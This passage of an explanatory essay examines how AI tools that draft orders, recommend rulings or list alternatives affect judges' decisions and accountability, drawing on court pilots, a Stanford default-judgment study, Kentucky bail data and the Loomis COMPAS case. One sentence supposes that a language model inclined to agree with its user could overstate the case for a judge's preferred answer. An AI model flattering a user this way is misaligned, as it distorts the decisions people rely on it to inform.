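Most of the claimed benefits concern speed. Ferrari and colleagues cite IBM for a report that some court systems have cut processing time by more than half. IBM has an interest in selling such systems, and the figure doesn't show whether the decisions were any better.

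### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

In February, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand, according to CalMatters, a California news organization. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and can draft orders and research memos. The court's contract is worth roughly $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement, and its civil and probate attorneys mainly use the tool to draft memos that help judges make decisions.

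A draft order is a more persuasive form of single recommendation, because it gives the judge the reasons and the wording along with the result. A memo could set out the case for two or three rulings and mark which points of law are uncertain, but it isn't clear whether Learned Hand's memos do this. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

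The Los Angeles court says it is testing the tool on motions judges have already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. Using old motions protects the people involved and lets the court compare the tool's draft with a ruling made without it. But a draft that matches the old ruling could still be wrong, and these tests can't show how a draft would influence a judge who hasn't yet decided.

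That influence worries one of the court's judges, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously. At a lunch, two judges who lead the criminal branch reportedly said that the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on petitions from prisoners who believe racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. The anonymous judge, who had not used the tool for such petitions, feared that courts would anchor on the draft and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Learned Hand's founder and the court's chief executive both denied any plans to use the tool for these petitions. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract would permit that use, and said the court was months or years away from adopting any such tool.

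### Stanford's assistant for default judgments

Stanford researchers have published much more about their tool. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant in a civil case fails to respond. This is common when a company buys old debts and sues the people who owe them. In California, fewer than 9% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When the defendant doesn't respond, court staff have to find any faults in the company's papers themselves, often in a few minutes per case.

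For *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues first checked 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted default judgment. In 37 of them, the court should have made the company suing correct its papers before granting judgment. Four judgments should have been for less money, and four should not have been granted.

The researchers then built an assistant that works in stages and checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within the four-year time limit.

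1. Software turns the scanned papers into text and finds the pages most relevant to a requirement.
2. A language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the quotes and tables that matter.
3. The software looks for each of these in the original papers and discards any it can't find.
4. The model uses what remains to write an explanation and a verdict, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".

Court staff can click on a quote to see it highlighted on the original page. This makes the verdict easier to check, but the tool still gives only one recommendation for each requirement, with no alternatives or confidence score.

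The tool therefore doesn't show when a requirement was hard to judge. To create an answer key, three law students independently reviewed each case, and the researchers took the majority view. On the last payment date and time limit, the reviewers' agreement was only 85%. They also marked 23 of 8,400 items "unclear", which the researchers counted as "Not Satisfied" because such cases need a closer look. That rule is sensible for a tool meant to raise warnings, but a staff attorney who sees "Not Satisfied" can't tell whether a document is missing or careful reviewers would disagree.

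#### Testing it on law students

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Everyone used a website with the same checklist of requirements, links to the papers and countdown timer, but only one group saw the assistant's verdicts and quotes. That group was right about 4.9 percentage points more often and spent 12.6 seconds (about a quarter) less on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. Students in that group were also more confident in their answers, by 2.6 points out of 100, but this difference was not statistically significant.

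The next table gives accuracy for four of the seven requirements, along with how the assistant did on its own.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

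The researchers note that students with the assistant often did better than either students or the assistant alone, which suggests that they didn't simply copy it. But their advantage over the assistant was small. A simple average over all seven requirements is about 93% for both the assistant and the students who used it, compared with 88% for students without it, so most of the improvement could have come from following good advice.

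The kinds of mistakes people made also changed, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Each group completed 217 case reviews, and the published rates allow a rough count of the errors.

| Requirement | Defects found, without → with assistant | Sound papers wrongly rejected, without → with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 → 34 of 35 | 44 → 24 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 → 13 of 17 | 27 → 10 |
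| Request matches the original complaint | 11 → 18 of 19 | 14 → 20 |

On the first two requirements, the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting papers that were in order. On the third, accuracy stayed at 90%, but students found seven more defects and wrongly rejected about six more sound requests. For a defendant about to lose part of her wages, catching more defects is a large improvement, but the accuracy figure doesn't show it. Benk and Miller found a similar pattern with word puzzles, where a recommendation changed how much evidence people required without changing how often they were right.

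Court staff might respond differently from the students, who were quick to reject papers. In a separate sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Staff who accept nearly everything have few wrongful rejections to correct, so the assistant would help them mainly by leading them to reject more. The experiment provides less evidence about that effect because the students already found most of the defects in several categories.

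The study had no group that saw the quotes without a verdict. Such a display would have been close to hypothesis-driven support, in which the software gathers the evidence and the reviewer decides what it proves. The savings were greatest on requirements where students had to search many pages for a specific fact, so the quotes may account for most of the savings. If so, a court could drop the verdicts and keep most of the benefit. But students might have needed the verdicts to know where to be suspicious.

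Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court before any permanent use of the assistant. They note that four hours is too short to show whether people would come to rely on it too much or too little over months.

### What judges say they want

In *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) describe three focus groups they held with 12 judges in the United Kingdom, including five from the Supreme Court. Their book chapter, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, covers the same discussions and adds some comments but no new participants. The judges were mostly talking about tools they might use one day, so their answers are evidence of their preferences, not of how they would behave.

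One judge was "absolutely certain" that AI could save 10% of working time by providing "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is", which is almost exactly what critics of single recommendations want to remove. The groups also thought AI could help with sentencing by analyzing the background and precedents and making a recommendation. Some judges welcomed the prospect of more consistent sentences.

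Others valued disagreement. Difficult cases go to a panel of judges, often three in the Court of Appeal and typically five in the Supreme Court, and one participant said that "you are more likely to be right with five judges over one". If each judge is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. Another judge presumed that there would be "no point" in several opinions in a world of AI, apparently because an algorithm would follow a single line of reasoning.

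A list of alternatives would only partly answer that objection. Three options from one language model come from the same training and can share the same mistake, so they are not independent opinions. A dissenting judge on a panel has read the papers, reached a different conclusion and is prepared to defend it to colleagues. The judges said they valued those conversations before and after a hearing, and no display in the experiments provides them.

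One judge quoted in the book chapter said that AI works on "a sort of predictive basis", which is not the kind of reasoning that goes into a judgment. This is a problem for confidence scores, because a score for how likely local judges are to make an order is such a prediction. The more clearly a county explained its 80%, the more obvious it would be to this judge that the number describes what courts do rather than what the law requires.

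One focus group participant worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and saw an advantage in AI because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is." Hypothesis-driven support gives up that advantage by asking judges to propose an answer first. Once Hale's judge has typed "cash bail," a language model that tends to agree with its user could overstate the case for it. Miller's design also requires evidence against the option, but someone would have to test whether the software presents both sides equally well once it has the judge's view.

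Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, wants software to ask questions. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) argues that a ruling depends on many small choices, such as which brief to read first and which facts to emphasize, and that today's tools hide these choices by going straight to a polished answer. She suggests that the software should

- ask the judge to frame the issue, then show her version next to the parties' versions
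- record her first inclination and show it to her again later
- point out facts she seems to be assuming, and whether the record supports them.

Her proposal combines hypothesis-driven support with committing to a view before seeing advice. She recognizes that a bad version could reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it, and that designers should check whether the questions work. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues justify her caution, since people who had committed to a correct answer often abandoned it when the AI disagreed.

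Dominguez Braswell already gives general-purpose AI tools standing instructions to make her pause and reflect. Her account describes actual use, but she is one enthusiastic judge, and she finds that the method works inconsistently and depends on the judge remembering to ask. She doubts that vendors will be eager to build something better, because pauses look bad on the usual measures. Worledge and colleagues, for example, used seconds saved as one of their two main results, and a display that made judges stop and think would have scored poorly on it.

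## Does the design make judges easier to hold to account?

Courts already hold a judge to account in three ways: the judge gives reasons, the prosecution and defense can challenge the information in front of the judge, and a higher court can review the result.

In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence that a judge imposed "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process", according to Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. It can also overturn a sentence based on facts outside the record or on a clearly improper factor, but the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on that factor. If Marcus Hale believed that software had improperly swayed his judge, a list of alternatives would help him only if it gave him better evidence of that.

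### The argument for a list

The argument that a list makes judges more accountable has five steps.

1. A list without a recommendation leaves the choice to the judge, so she can't blame the software for it.
2. The court keeps a copy of the list, which shows the orders she could have chosen but did not.
3. The parties and the appeal court can see that copy.
4. They can therefore ask her why she rejected the other options.
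5. Her answer will be her real reason for the order.

The second and third steps depend on the court's rules about records, which could apply equally to a single recommendation.

The list also adds less to the fourth step than it may seem. Hale's lawyer already knows that the law allows supervised release, and he can ask why the judge refused it even if she used no software. The list would also tell him that the system rated supervised release as a plausible order. That might help him on appeal, but only if the court knew what "plausible" meant, and there is no agreed correct order to check the rating against.

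### Does a recommendation protect judges from blame?

The first step assumes that judges can avoid blame by pointing to a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for signs of this in about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases. After an arrest, a court officer gave the defendant a risk score from 0 to 24 and then phoned a judge, who set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not pass on the score.

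In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed had to give an officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Officers calculated risk the same way as before. Even so, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money, which had been 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

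Some of that rise may have come from better information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the line between scores of 13 and 14, whose risks were almost the same. Those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail before the law, and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14. After an adjustment for judges who had not previously used the risk level, the estimate could be as low as 4.6 percentage points, or about 30% of that rate.

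Albright also looked at people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so they learned nothing new from the label. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright explains these results with a model of blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then misses court, everyone can see her mistake. If she wrongly keeps him in jail by setting bail that he can't pay, the mistake stays hidden. In the model, she requires money when

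P(jail) × cost of jailing him < P(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake

where P(jail) is the chance that he stays in jail if she requires money, and P(misconduct) is the chance that he misses court or is arrested again if she doesn't. The costs are what she expects her reputation to suffer.

Suppose Hale has a 27% risk of missing court, no risk of a new arrest, and a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail. His judge counts jailing him as a loss of 4 and a visible mistake as a loss of 10. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2 if she requires money and 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 if she releases him, so she requires money. Now suppose the software recommends release, and she expects three of the ten units of blame to shift to the software if he misses court. Her expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.27 × 7 = 1.89, so she releases him, although neither his risk nor her estimate of it has changed.

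The Kentucky data fit this model but don't prove it. Albright measured decisions, not blame, and the direct evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal, such as New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people. Kentucky's recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set the policy. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason. In another abstract of the paper, Albright refers more cautiously to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort involved.

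A laboratory experiment offers some support for the idea that incentives matter. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked lay people to make bail decisions with advice from a machine. Paying participants for being right did not make them respond more to the advice, but paying them for following it did. The wish to avoid blame might affect judges in a similar way, although the risk of losing an election is very different from that of losing a few dollars.

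### What a list would do to that protection

If a recommendation does protect judges, replacing it with a list may extend that protection to more orders rather than remove it. Hale's prediction set contained supervised release and a promise to appear, so his judge could choose either and later say that the software had listed it. The table shows what she could point to on each kind of screen, assuming the court kept a full record.

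| Display | Orders she could defend by pointing to the screen | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation, with or without a score | Supervised release | Whether she followed the recommendation |
| Ranked list with scores | Supervised release, and less easily the others | How far down the list she went |
| Prediction set | Supervised release or a promise to appear | Whether her order was on the list |
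| Two-sided display | Supervised release or detention | Which of the two orders she chose, if either |
| Hypothesis-driven support | Any order for which she found evidence | Which orders she tested, and in what sequence |

No experiment has tested whether judges would use the screens this way. But the table suggests that a prediction set could be worse for accountability than a single recommendation, because it would give a judge an excuse for more than one order. A list of every lawful order, with no scores, would protect her least, because it would be the same in every case and so couldn't explain her choice.

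Adding scores restores the protection for a judge who picks the top option. Hale's judge could defend supervised release by citing its 62% score. If she ordered a promise to appear and the defendant missed court, a reporter could write that she had picked an option with a score of only 21%. The reporter might not know what the score measured, which could be, for example, the share of local judges who would have made the same order.

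Albright gives a real example of such criticism from Milwaukee, where a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail later committed a lethal crime. People called for his removal partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A judge who remembers such a case might avoid low-scoring options even when she has good reasons to choose one.

Many American judges also answer to voters, which may make them defer more to algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra scrutiny did not seem to make judges use the algorithm better.

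These judges may have wanted either protection from blame or to look tough on crime. The study has no clear way to separate these motives when the recommendation is to detain. In either case, a ranked list that put detention first would probably have had a similar effect.

### Would the defendant see the list?

The case of Eric Loomis tested what a court has to show a defendant. Wisconsin accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His presentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, as three bars on a scale of one to ten, all showing a high risk. The judge ruled out probation and imposed sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in prison.

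Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of the scores, because the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. In an earlier case, the US Supreme Court had ruled in favor of a man sentenced to death partly because of information his lawyers never saw. Wisconsin's courts had applied the same principle to lesser penalties.

Bradley found that Loomis's position was different. He and the judge had the same copy of the scores. The report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his earlier arrests, which he could check for mistakes. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The court upheld his sentence.

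By the same reasoning, a judge who used a list of alternatives at sentencing would probably have to show it to the defendant. But seeing the list might not be enough for him to dispute it. The options in Hale's prediction set depended partly on the error rate the designer had accepted, so his lawyer would need to know that rate. The lawyer would also need to know where the vendor's past cases came from. An expert witness for Loomis similarly testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

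Disclosure can also conflict with the secrecy of a judge's deliberations. Many legal systems keep a judge's notes, drafts and private discussions confidential so that she can consider an unpopular idea without having to defend it. Disclosing a prediction set raises little difficulty because it is information she received, like a presentence report. The record from a hypothesis-driven display is closer to her notes, because it would show if she typed "detention" first and then changed her mind.

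Publishing that record might discourage the judge from testing options that would look harsh or lenient. Keeping it secret would leave others less to examine than the other displays do, even though this display was designed to involve the judge most in the reasoning.

A court could give both sides the software's evidence for and against all four orders before the hearing, but protect the judge's deliberation by keeping confidential which orders the judge looked at. Hale's lawyer could then answer the evidence about the missed court date with the hospital record. He could answer the AI-written arguments on a two-sided display in the same way. But this takes time, and Kentucky's judges set bail over the phone within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail.

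### Are the recorded reasons the real ones?

The argument's last step is the weakest, because a judge can choose reasons to fit a decision she has already made. Longer displays make this easier. A single recommendation for supervised release supports only one of Hale's four possible orders, but with a ranked list, a judge who wanted cash bail could write that the system had "identified it as an option" and leave out its score of 12%.

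The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* covers the work of Sino Esthappan, a graduate student who interviewed judges extensively about risk scores. He found a more complicated picture than the conflict between humans and technology he had expected. As the headline suggests, some judges may use a score to justify a decision when it suits them. Interviews can show that this happens but can't establish how often.

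A court could check across many cases whether a judge mentions the list mainly when it supports her order. Suppose she makes 50 orders that match the top option on her list and 50 that don't, and she mentions the list in 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. She is probably using it as support for some decisions and ignoring it for others. That would be a reason not to take her references to the list at face value, though it wouldn't show that any particular order was wrong.

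Even in Loomis's case, it was hard to tell how much the score had mattered. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. When Loomis later challenged the sentence, the same judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and that he had used the scores only to corroborate his findings.

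Bradley accepted the judge's account and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. The account may well have been accurate, but nobody could check it because there was no record of the judge's view before he saw the scores.

The Wisconsin court requires judges to explain which factors, apart from the COMPAS score, independently support the sentence. This gives an appeals court stated reasons to review. But the requirement is easy to satisfy, since almost every defendant has committed a crime of some seriousness and many have a record. A judge who followed the score without thinking could list the same factors as one who ignored it.

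Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who wants to avoid an appeal therefore has a reason not to mention a score she has looked at. She would have the same reason not to mention a list of alternatives, unless the court's system automatically recorded what she had seen.

Two other members of the court wrote separately about how judges may use a score. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack distinguishes considering a score from relying on it, and points out that the judge had mentioned COMPAS only "in passing". The distinction makes sense in principle, but an appeal court reads the same words whether the judge considered the score or relied on it.

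Justice Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, would have gone further and required a judge who considers a risk tool to put "a meaningful process of reasoning" about it on the record. With a ranked list, the judge might have to explain why the 62% deserved any weight in Hale's case. This requirement would be harder to meet with a stock phrase, but a judge could still come up with her explanation after deciding.

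### Warnings beside the score

The Wisconsin court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. It has to tell the judge that

- the company has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
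- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on people in Wisconsin
- the corrections department was meant to use the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

A confidence score is a caution like the court's warnings, but it changes from case to case. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether those warnings work. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

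The warnings changed how likely participants thought each defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they were. But they did not change participants' bail decisions or make them better at identifying who reoffended. The results were much the same when the researchers put the warnings in plainer language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

The estimates may have shifted too little to change decisions. If a participant would detain anyone with a risk above 50%, a warning that lowered her estimate from 65% to 58% would not change her decision. A low confidence score could likewise make a judge less sure of an order that she still makes.

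Stronger measures did change decisions, but made them worse. When the researchers paid participants for correct answers, gave them feedback and showed them strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice less often and were especially likely to reject it when it was closer to the truth. The warnings made them more suspicious but didn't help them tell which advice to doubt.

The participants were lay people, and a judge might take a warning from her own state's highest court more seriously. Still, the experiment weakens one part of the reasoning in Loomis. The Wisconsin court concluded that the sentencing judge knew the tool's limits, and it based this partly on his copy of the report, which stated some of them. But participants who had read the warnings made the same decisions as people who had not. Likewise, a copy of a list in Hale's file would prove that the software had displayed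 other options, but not that his judge had thought about them.

### Public trust is not accountability

Explaining the use of AI can make people more willing to accept a court's decision. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

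Both explanations increased trust. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. The researchers found the explanations built trust mainly because people felt the court was treating them with respect.

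Appeals are one of the main ways to correct a judge, though a court might welcome fewer of them. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and an explanation persuades ten not to appeal. This saves everyone time if all ten lost rightly, but leaves ten mistakes in place if all ten lost wrongly. A study that distinguished these effects would have to vary whether the decision was right and compare how often people appealed, but the reported results are averages over everyone who got each kind of explanation.

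*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on perceived fairness with 7,651 participants. People considered decisions by a machine less fair than decisions by a human judge. The gap at least partly closed when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Like the Dublin study, this is evidence about how fair a procedure looks to the public. The public might consider a judge's decisions fair even if she approved every recommendation without reading the file, because she would still have had the final say.

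### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act treats software that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk. Its duties for such systems are now due to apply from December 2027. Article 13 requires a provider to make the system transparent enough for a court to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that include the system's accuracy. A court might learn that a tool is right 85% of the time, but it could not use that overall figure as a confidence score for Hale's case.

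Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be aware of automation bias and able to reject the system's output. Neither article requires the software to offer alternatives, so software that gives a single recommendation could comply. Requiring awareness also demands little, because people can know about a tool's limits without deciding any differently, as in the warning experiment.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, guides senior judges and officials in England and Wales on how courts should adopt AI, including pilots, training and transparency. Under this policy, AI will be subject to strict safeguards and robust testing, and will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Any of Hale's six screens could fit that description, because each leaves the final order to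 the judge.

The American rules deal more directly with the reasons judges give. Kentucky asked judges for a reason only when they departed from the recommendation. Wisconsin requires reasons for the sentence whether or not the judge agrees with the score. A court whose software listed alternatives would need a rule closer to Wisconsin's, because there would be no single recommendation for a judge to depart from.

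A court could make the rule more specific by tying it to the purpose of bail. Albright describes the legal aim as the lowest bail that will get the defendant to court and keep the public safe, so the rule could require a judge to explain why the next milder order would not be enough. If Hale's judge ordered cash bail, she would write a sentence or two on why weekly check-ins wouldn't work for him, and a higher court could compare her explanation with the file. A court could adopt this rule with any of the six screens, or without software.
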